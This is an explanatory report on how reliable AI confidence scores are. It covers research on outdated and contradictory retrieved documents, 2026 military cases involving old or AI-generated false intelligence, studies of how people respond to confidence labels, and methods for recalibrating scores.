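Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates help models recognize outdated documents, using 50 changes for which an official source gave a clear date. They showed the models the same old document twice and altered only the supposed date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. With dates alone, the models changed their answers only a little. When the researchers added a statement of when the old advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

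An engineer can tell from "valid until 30 June 2024" whether a document has expired, but "written in 2019" leaves open whether anything has changed since. The large models could apply a clear rule but did not work out from the dates that they needed one. In a separate test, models sometimes recognised that a document was outdated or doubtful and followed it anyway. So even when an assistant tells an operator that "this guidance may be outdated", its recommendation may not take this into account.

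### When documents contradict one another

Ahmed and colleagues did not measure confidence, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *NOVA*, using passages that were false instead of outdated. They tested four small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. With passages that ordinary search programs had found in Wikipedia, the confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE between 0.41 and 0.58 depending on the model and the search program. The scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.68.

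To find out why, the researchers controlled which passages the models received. In one condition, a model received only a passage that supported the correct answer. In another, it also received two passages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that supported a wrong answer. For the two models whose results the paper describes in detail, the added passages raised ECE by an average of 31.6% and 35.1% and lowered AUROC by 9.1% and 16.1%. The models' answers followed one side of the contradiction, with about the same average confidence as when there was none.

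When Liu, Wang and colleagues added passages that were unrelated to the question, or on topic but without the answer, average confidence rose and the scores became worse at ranking the answers. A recommendation with a long list of sources may therefore come with a higher score even if only one of them supports it.

These were small models, and larger ones may handle contradictions better. The false passages also outnumbered the true one two to one, which would mislead many people. Still, both studies suggest that operators cannot count on a low score to warn them of outdated or contradictory documents. An outdated document can change a model's answer, and a contradiction between documents does not necessarily lower the model's confidence.

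Liu, Wang and colleagues propose that when documents contradict one another, a model should fall back on the answer and the confidence it would have had without them. This makes sense if the extra documents are false and the fact is old. It fails when the fact has recently changed, because the newest document may be the only correct source and the model would fall back on an outdated answer. The contradiction alone doesn't show which case applies, so someone has to find out when each document was valid and where its content came from.

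### The school in Minab

Two military cases from 2026 show what can happen when people act on old or false data. There is no known evidence that a displayed confidence score influenced the decision in either case. They are relevant here because a score would not have revealed that the data was old or false.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, though other counts differ. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall appeared between the two sometime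 from 2013 to 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images.

American records still listed the building as part of the base. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, took the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and other newspapers, says that an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after the US had classified it, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement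 is years behind schedule.

The imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder's summary. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall had been standing for about three years or more. If these dates are right, the imagery's age alone cannot explain the mistake, because the imagery should have shown the wall. The building's classification was older, dating from before the building became a school. A display that gave the date of the imagery would therefore have made the evidence look more recent than the classification it supposedly supported.

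The 2019 note also shows a limit of the formula. An average rate of change is a reasonable guide for someone who knows only the age of a record, but someone who had read the note would have known that the record was almost certainly out of date. A system that could search only the target database could not have found the note, however recent its index was. If it had given 95% to the statement that the building belonged to the base, that number would have measured how well the site matched its database entry.

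The military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines data from many sources and can suggest targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets across the campaign. The system used Anthropic's model Claude, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

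Other reports attribute this strike to people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. In their account, analysts missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database, and overlooked subtle changes in the satellite images. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Khaama Press' Persian summary, *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), mentions a series of failures, including old intelligence that still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard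 facility.

These accounts can all be true, since a program may rank or present thousands of targets without creating the faulty entry for one of them. The official findings would help settle the question. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the official report in April and Central Command has held it since. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in mid-October that the Pentagon would not publish it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

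Speed makes old records more dangerous, whoever made the mistake. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by The Decoder. If 1% of the entries behind such a list were out of date, about 30 targets would be wrong. The US military has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did this for the site. Albergotti mentions that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a simpler check might have been enough.

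### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing sources familiar with the episode. The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report.

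According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

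Fresher data would not have helped here. The report was new, and the manifest may have been too. In the formula, the record's age was close to zero, but *q* was also close to zero because the central claim had never been true. A confidence score from the chatbot might have been low, which would have been useful, or it might have been high. The reporting does not identify which chatbot the analyst used, so we can't check that model's calibration record.

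The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. It presented a chatbot's guess as a finished intelligence report, and readers had no obvious way to see that a machine had inferred a key statement in it. Any doubt in the chatbot's answer could have been lost at this step. If another assistant had later searched the military's files for information about the ship, it could have found the report, treated it as evidence and given the same false claim a high confidence score.

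The same mechanism can make a false claim look well supported. Suppose three later reports repeat the claim about the cargo, each in its own words. An assistant that finds these and the original would see four documents that agree, although they contain only one piece of evidence between them. Shostack (2026), in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, suggests that the analyst or the commander could have asked which parts of the report came from AI and whether anyone had checked the key facts. Those questions would have led to the manifest, which a person could have read.

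### What an operator needs to know about the data

The experiments and the two cases suggest what an operator should be able to find out about each fact on which a recommendation depends:

- when someone last observed or confirmed it, and how, for example by a visit, a photograph or a second reading of an older file;
- when it stops or stopped applying, and which record replaces it;
- how quickly facts of this kind tend to change;
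- where it first came from, and whether the sources that repeat it are copies of one another;
- whether a person observed it or an AI system inferred it;
- which sources contradict it;
- which databases the assistant searched, how recent their indexes are, and which relevant databases it could not reach.

The Leeds recommendation depends on hundreds of details, such as the router's clock settings, but only the few that would change the decision if they were wrong need this treatment. For those few, the last item on the list is easy to forget because it concerns something absent. "No newer record found" is reassuring only if the assistant searched the places where a newer record would be. In Minab's case, a search of the target database would have produced that message.

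Software can use some of these details before the operator sees anything. Ahmed and colleagues tested a program that reordered search results by relevance, date, and signs that a newer document had replaced them. Each set of results contained one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that turned wrong fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The improvement was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

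Wrong dates are likely to be common, because most systems record when a file changed, not when anyone last checked what it describes. The move to new software in November gave the entry for port 12 a new date, though nobody had checked the cable. A formal review can also make old data look current. Staff reviewed the building in Minab more than once, and a "last reviewed" field could have shown a recent date beside a description that had been false for years. An old fact with a recent timestamp is more dangerous than one with no date, because the timestamp gives the operator a reason to stop checking.

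A date is useful only when it is recorded with the event it refers to. "Updated 30 November 2026" may refer to a software change. An engineer who reads "auditor saw the cable in port 12, December 2023" knows how old the evidence is and can quickly renew it by looking at the port again.

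## What do people do when they are shown a confidence score?

People tend to follow advice more often when it comes with a high confidence score, even if the advice is wrong. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how well the scores separate right advice from wrong, and on how well people would do without the advice. Most of the experiments used members of the public, and there is less evidence on trained staff.

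### Labels that fit the advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggested answer, supposedly from an AI that was highly, moderately or slightly confident in it, and could change their answers. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had got about 26% right.

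For eight puzzles, the label matched whether the advice was right, with a high label on right advice or a low label on wrong advice. For seven puzzles the label did not match, and the remaining five had a medium label.

| | Label fitted | Label did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism | 0.54 | 6.29 |

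Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when the advice is wrong. The figure here is the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice to how often they kept it. Conservatism is the opposite error, and its figure is the ratio of how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice to how often they accepted it. Both are odds ratios, so a value above 1 means the error was more common than the better response.

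People were more likely to give up their own correct answers when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence, though they still kept them more often than not. Labeling correct advice low-confidence had a larger effect, as people rejected that advice far more often than they accepted it and so missed most of its benefit.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale, giving an average of 2.48 to advice labelled high-confidence and 1.87 to advice labelled low-confidence. Whether the label fitted made much less difference, with an average of 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it did not. A supplier who relied on user ratings would therefore have more reason to make a system sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

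The 20-point gain is larger than we should expect from a calibrated score, because Fregosi and colleagues call advice "calibrated" only when right advice has a high confidence label or wrong advice has a low one. Nobody could label every case this way without knowing the answers. Advice with a calibrated score of 90% is wrong one time in ten, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

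Score B from the first section, which was perfectly calibrated, shows the difference. If a screen showed its 95% as "high" and its 70% as "low", 820 of the 1,000 recommendations would be either right advice labelled "high" or wrong advice labelled "low". Of the other 180, 40 would be wrong advice labelled "high" and 140 would be right advice labelled "low", the kind participants mostly rejected.

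The experiment also can't show whether a label is better than none, because nobody saw the advice without one. Every participant saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the 18-point gap.

### Trust without better decisions

An older experiment did include people who saw no score. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each worker made 40 predictions and could replace each one with the AI's. Half of the workers saw a well-calibrated score in the form "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

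Workers who saw the score relied on the AI much more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no score relied on it about equally often whatever its confidence. The score therefore made workers' trust follow the AI's actual reliability more closely, but it did not make their final predictions more accurate.

This is probably because the workers could not do better than the AI when it was unsure. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Suppose the Leeds engineer sees a score of 60% and would otherwise make a guess with a 50% chance of being right. The low score is a good reason to check the AI's answer, but not to replace it with the guess, which is less likely to be right.

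Steyvers and colleagues found the same with language models. Their 301 participants saw answers from three older models, each with an explanation but no score, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions they tended to overestimate it. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own scores.

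Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting errors. In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their responses with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then selected the responses in which the phrase matched the model's own score. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when participants answered the questions themselves, matching the phrases to the scores did not raise their accuracy. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

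People also weigh scores against other information. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence changed what people believed about an answer, but the accuracy they had seen for themselves had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. In a test of cooperative question answering, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and that its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

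People sometimes move away from confident advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements were true, with the help of a fictitious lie detector. They told one group that the detector was right 89% of the time and the other group 54%. People followed the more accurate detector more closely. But across both groups, the more confident a verdict was, the further people's judgements were from it, especially when it accused someone of lying.

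People have more room to move away from a verdict near the end of a scale, which could explain part of this result but not the difference between accusations and other verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone. Human involvement either worsened the detector's performance or did not improve it. People therefore do not defer to a high score in every kind of decision.

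### Numbers or words?

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier research which found that words feel more natural to people, while numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. People can still interpret the same number differently. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels instead of percentages partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

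When a model expresses confidence in words such as "likely", the operator may read them as a different probability from the one the model assigned. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared language models' interpretations of such words with the results of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people did, but gave them higher probabilities. Suppose a model uses "likely" for a probability of 80%, and the operator reads it as 70%. The operator will then be too cautious, even if the 80% was accurate.

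Readers may also disagree about how uncertain a response sounds. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias and colleagues had people rate 240 model responses to scenarios such as whether to engage an approaching ship. Across all raters, agreement about uncertainty was close to chance (0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). Pairs of raters with at least five responses in common agreed much better, so the low figure may partly reflect how little the raters' assignments overlapped.

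A tentative tone may not be enough to warn readers. In *But it sounded confident*, members of the public read medical advice from a chatbot and rated it as confident whether its wording was assured or tentative. The phrases Steyvers and colleagues used did have a strong effect, perhaps because each began the response and referred directly to the answer. But a warning that readers notice can also make them doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

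Another problem with percentages is that people don't always treat them as a calculation would. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed online workers a forecast of the chance of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second task, workers decided whether to approve loans. Recalibrating the rain forecasts cut their expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but the workers did not report trusting them more.

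Calibration alone also did not bring decisions closer to the predictions. That took a second correction, based on prospect theory. According to this theory from behavioural economics, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the formula and setting that Nizri and colleagues used, a displayed 90% has the effect of about 79%. To make people act as if the chance were 90%, the screen would have to show about 97%. The adjusted number might help someone who goes by impressions, but it would mislead an operator who compares it with a threshold.

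None of these studies compared numbers with words among operators at work, so the choice between them rests largely on evidence from the public.

### Can people learn to discount a bad score?

An operator who uses the same system every day might learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this kind of learning with 200 members of the public. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving coloured dots for a second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, and participants judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the score was the only useful information. After each round, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

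| Type of score | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 rounds, or about nine minutes, to correct for scores that were too high or too low. The reversed score was harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

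The task was much easier than learning about a real system. The score separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect judge could have been correct 97% of the time (an AUROC above 0.99). Many current models are closer to 0.7. Participants also received immediate feedback, and the fault in the scores never changed. An operator may wait weeks for feedback or never receive it, and may have to start learning again when the supplier changes the prompt or the model.

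*Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians, despite their professional training, also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers didn't tell them whether the AI had passed any tests, and suspect that most assumed it had.

### Clinicians

A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two that tested the effect of showing how certain an AI was. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis, but performance fell when the AI was highly certain. In the other, explanations helped experts with uncertain recommendations but did not help non-experts. *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which clinicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came with confidence information.

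One experiment shows why such results should be interpreted cautiously. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI's suggestions, and then with suggestions plus a confidence percentage for each of the three diagnoses. The AI was right 81% of the time. The researchers counted its confidence as high if its top percentage was at least 90%, and as low otherwise.

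Low scores reduced clinicians' trust in suggestions by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points, compared with suggestions that had no score, on a scale that went up to 5. Clinicians also took longer over images with low scores. High scores did not significantly raise trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract states that they raised trust substantially.

Clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores than with no score. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, but the evidence for that is weak. Every clinician saw the suggestions without scores first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The images with high scores may also have differed in difficulty from the others. With low scores, accuracy was 8.7 points lower, yet Rezaeian and colleagues found only the smaller drop statistically significant, which is odd enough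 to justify repeating the experiment.

A score can also help clinicians without appearing on the screen. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the system withheld predictions when its confidence was low. On cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right diagnosis 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI's predictions and 62% when the system withheld the uncertain ones. Withholding them recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but it also led to more missed diagnoses.

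Other studies show how strongly clinicians can respond to advice, though they do not isolate the effect of a score. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

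Dermatologists were much harder to influence in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, whether the AI was right or wrong. When their own diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right one in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their diagnosis in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They gave up a right diagnosis in the other 14%, a slightly higher rate than the 10% at which they corrected a wrong one.

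The same people can be prone to both errors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice. A general warning to trust the AI less would have reduced the first error but probably increased the second. These participants needed help telling good advice from bad, which a score with good discrimination could provide.

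### Soldiers and time pressure

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read either that the adviser had completed extensive testing and training for such conditions or that this was still under way, but they did not see a score for each case.

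In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested, changing 8.5% of their answers when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public changed about 11.5% in both cases. Military training may explain the cadets' caution, but they also knew more about AI and took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

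Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because every unchanged answer counts as a rejection, apparently even when the person had already answered correctly.

Everyone in that experiment worked under a time limit, so it can't show what effect the limit had. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this in pathology, where specialists made some of their estimates under time pressure. Wrong AI guidance overturned correct assessments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the consequences worse, because the specialists relied more on the AI and their performance fell. It is still unknown whether seeing a confidence score would make hurried staff more or less careful. None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts or network engineers, for whom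 the question also matters.

### Does a score help people choose, or lend authority to errors?

There is evidence that confidence scores both help and mislead people. Scores helped the census workers see when the AI was more reliable, but high labels led puzzle-solvers to accept both right and wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, averaging 5.9 on a seven-point scale against 5.6 when it was low. Explanations made no difference to this. An operator who feels surer of a decision has less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

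Exaggerated scores usually do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), overconfident scores led people to follow wrong advice, underconfident scores led them to reject right advice, and both reduced the benefit of having an AI. But Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This can happen when people would otherwise ignore too much good advice, as the dermatologists did. Exaggerating confidence is still risky, because it also makes wrong advice more persuasive.

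The net effect depends on the quality of the score and on how much attention people still pay when it is high. In the first section, the Leeds engineer had time to check 200 of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which were wrong. Checking at random found about 20 of the errors, while starting with Score B's lowest scores found 60. Suppose the engineer also notices half of the remaining errors just by reading the advice. Half is plausible, since clinicians who saw the AI's predictions in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* still made the right diagnosis in 53% of the cases that the AI got wrong. Without a score, the engineer would then find about 60 errors in total, 20 by checking and 40 by reading.

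With Score B, the engineer would find as many errors even if they accepted everything scored 95% without reading it, and would find more if they kept reading. A weaker score might place only 30 errors among the lowest 200. The engineer would then have to notice at least 30 of the other 70, or 43%, to do as well as without a score. If high scores made the engineer less attentive, so that they noticed 40% of those 70 errors instead of 50%, they would find fewer errors than without a score.

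## How far can the scores be improved?

A few dozen marked answers can be enough to bring a model's confidence scores close to its average accuracy. It is harder to improve how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Most improvements shrink when the questions change.

### Recalibration

Recalibration converts raw scores into the accuracy observed at those scores. An organisation marks past recommendations as right or wrong, fits a conversion to them and applies it to new scores. Two common conversions use the log-odds of a score *s*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which are 0 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*, while Platt scaling multiplies them by a number *a* and adds a number *b*. Both then turn the result back into a percentage. Isotonic regression finds the conversion with the smallest squared error on the marked cases, using no set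 formula but requiring that a higher raw score never becomes a lower converted one.

Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 recommendations with an average score of 91.5%, and 750 were right. The last three columns show how each method would change those scores.

| Raw score | Cases | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 50% | 59% | 45% | 45% |
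| 80% | 100 | 40% | 64% | 54% | 45% |
| 90% | 300 | 70% | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| 99% | 500 | 90% | 88% | 90% | 90% |

Temperature scaling, with *T* at 2.3, does worst on the low scores because it can pull them towards 50% but not past it. Platt scaling can move scores past 50% because *b* (here −0.75, with *a* at 0.65) lowers all the log-odds. Isotonic regression merges the two lowest groups because accuracy was lower at 80% than at 70%. With 100 cases in each group, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

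None of these conversions can separate right and wrong answers that have the same raw score. The 500 recommendations scored 99% include 50 errors, which still share a score with the 450 right answers after conversion. Temperature and Platt scaling also keep the order of the scores, provided *a* is positive, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression changes AUROC only by adding ties.

In the Oxford benchmark, Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the confidence scores of five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly got wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.61–0.89 to 0.02–0.06, and for one model, fitting the regression to 50 marked answers worked about as well as using 1,000. But the average gain over all thresholds, which had been as low as −3.86, rose only to about zero, the same as never answering.

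Llama 3.3's result improved from −2.97 to 0.024. The model gets about 19% of these questions right, and assigning every answer a confidence score of 19% would give 0.020. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning how often the model is right overall, rather than from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The improvement is still useful, because an operator who believed the raw scores would have acted on many wrong answers.

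A conversion fitted to one kind of task can make the scores worse on another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had eight small open models judge whether answers were correct on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising. They then applied conversions fitted on one kind of task to another. Platt scaling gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores in 34% of the 448 combinations, isotonic regression in 33% and temperature scaling in 13%. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 marked answers from the new task gave a worse Brier score in 9%.

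Each test used only 24 answers, so single results are noisy, but a later check with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Its raw scores were better than those of the small models. Platt conversions fitted to other tasks made them worse on average, while fitting to 16 answers from the task itself improved them.

### Asking in a better way

A designer can change how the model produces a score instead of correcting it afterwards. Wu and colleagues asked models for three candidate answers with a probability for each, then used the most probable answer. This improved the average gain for all five models they tested; Llama 3.3's rose from −2.97 to −0.25. The gain was still negative for all five, and the scores ranked the answers about as well as before.

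Asking for several guesses does not improve calibration for every model. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, compared this kind of prompt with P(True) on the same questions. ECE was lower with several guesses than with P(True) for GPT-4.1 (0.34 against 0.55) but higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.54 against 0.41).

The DINCO method tests whether a model would be just as confident in a different answer. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990, though at most one can be true. DINCO has the model generate alternatives to its answer and rate each one in a separate prompt. If the ratings, including the original, add up to more than 100%, DINCO divides the original rating by the total. With a third rating of 30% for 1985, the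 total would be 150%, and the score for 1980 would fall from 60% to 40%. A small language model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. DINCO then averages the result with an agreement score from five runs.

The separate prompts matter because a model that sees all the alternatives together can adjust its numbers to add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. For GPT-4.1, DINCO reduced ECE from 0.55 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79. It used about a third more computation than an agreement score from ten runs. In a test with a smaller model, an agreement score from 100 runs still did not match DINCO. Without token probabilities, however, ECE for GPT-4.1 was 0.16 and AUROC only 0.61.

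DINCO should work best when a model lacks the relevant information and gives almost any claim a high rating. If the model strongly favors a false answer, it will rate the alternatives low and the false answer's score will stay high. The alternatives must also be mutually exclusive. A failing module and a damaged cable can both contribute to packet loss in Leeds, so high ratings for both need not be inconsistent.

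Models tend to state only a few round numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer scores by weighting each possible digit by its token probability. If a model asked for a score out of ten is 70% likely to write 9 and 30% likely to write 8, the weighted score is 8.7. This gives an operator more thresholds to choose from without extra runs, and it improved the average accuracy of the accepted answers by 2.3 points across thresholds. The method requires access to token probabilities.

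Operators also can't always tell from a single score why an agent is unsure. Matsnev had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from the chance that the request lacked important details. If that chance reached a threshold, the agent asked the user a question. Half of the tasks in the test were deliberately incomplete. On household tasks, a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise was on average 73% higher across five models than with a single confidence score. An engineer can answer "Which of the two Leeds links do you mean?" in seconds, but may not guess from a score of 55% that the request was ambiguous.

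### A score for each claim

A recommendation can contain several claims, only some of which are right. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) split each response into statements of at most 15 words that make sense on their own. They had a model rate each statement, and in some versions also used how often the statement appeared in repeated responses. They then recalibrated the ratings on claims marked for correctness. The engineer in Leeds would see separate scores for "the optical module is failing" and "the module causes the packet loss", and could check the more doubtful one.

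On trivia questions, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.006 with this method, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of a single score. The percentages were more accurate, but they ranked the answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77. For Llama 3.1 8B, the claim method had an ECE of 0.20, much worse than Platt scaling's 0.013. Scoring claims separately is more useful for long texts. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test on biographies, DINCO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B's claims from 0.43 to 0.08.

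The method of Abbasli and colleagues failed on questions built around common misconceptions and false premises, where GPT-4o's ECE rose to 0.41. The model gave fluent, consistent answers that were untrue, and the scores reflected its confidence. A procedure in which one model cross-examines another for contradictions had an ECE of 0.11 on the same questions. The procedure did much worse for some other models, including Mistral 7B.

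### Rewarding honest scores

Ordinary post-training rewards right answers whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include the Brier score. A model receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence *q* and that result. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the squared difference averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the average reward is

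*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The average reward, *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The *p*² term also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right, since stating 70% for an answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49.

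A logarithmic penalty would also make it best to report the true probability, but it could reward deliberate errors. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong and given with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way, calling the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The questions required facts from several paragraphs, and some of the paragraphs had been removed. ECE was 0.03, against 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, ECE was 0.21 rather than 0.46, and AUROC was 0.68 rather than 0.50. Part of the benefit came from having the model write an analysis of its doubts. Without the analysis, ECE on the original task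 was 0.09, but the responses were less than half as long.

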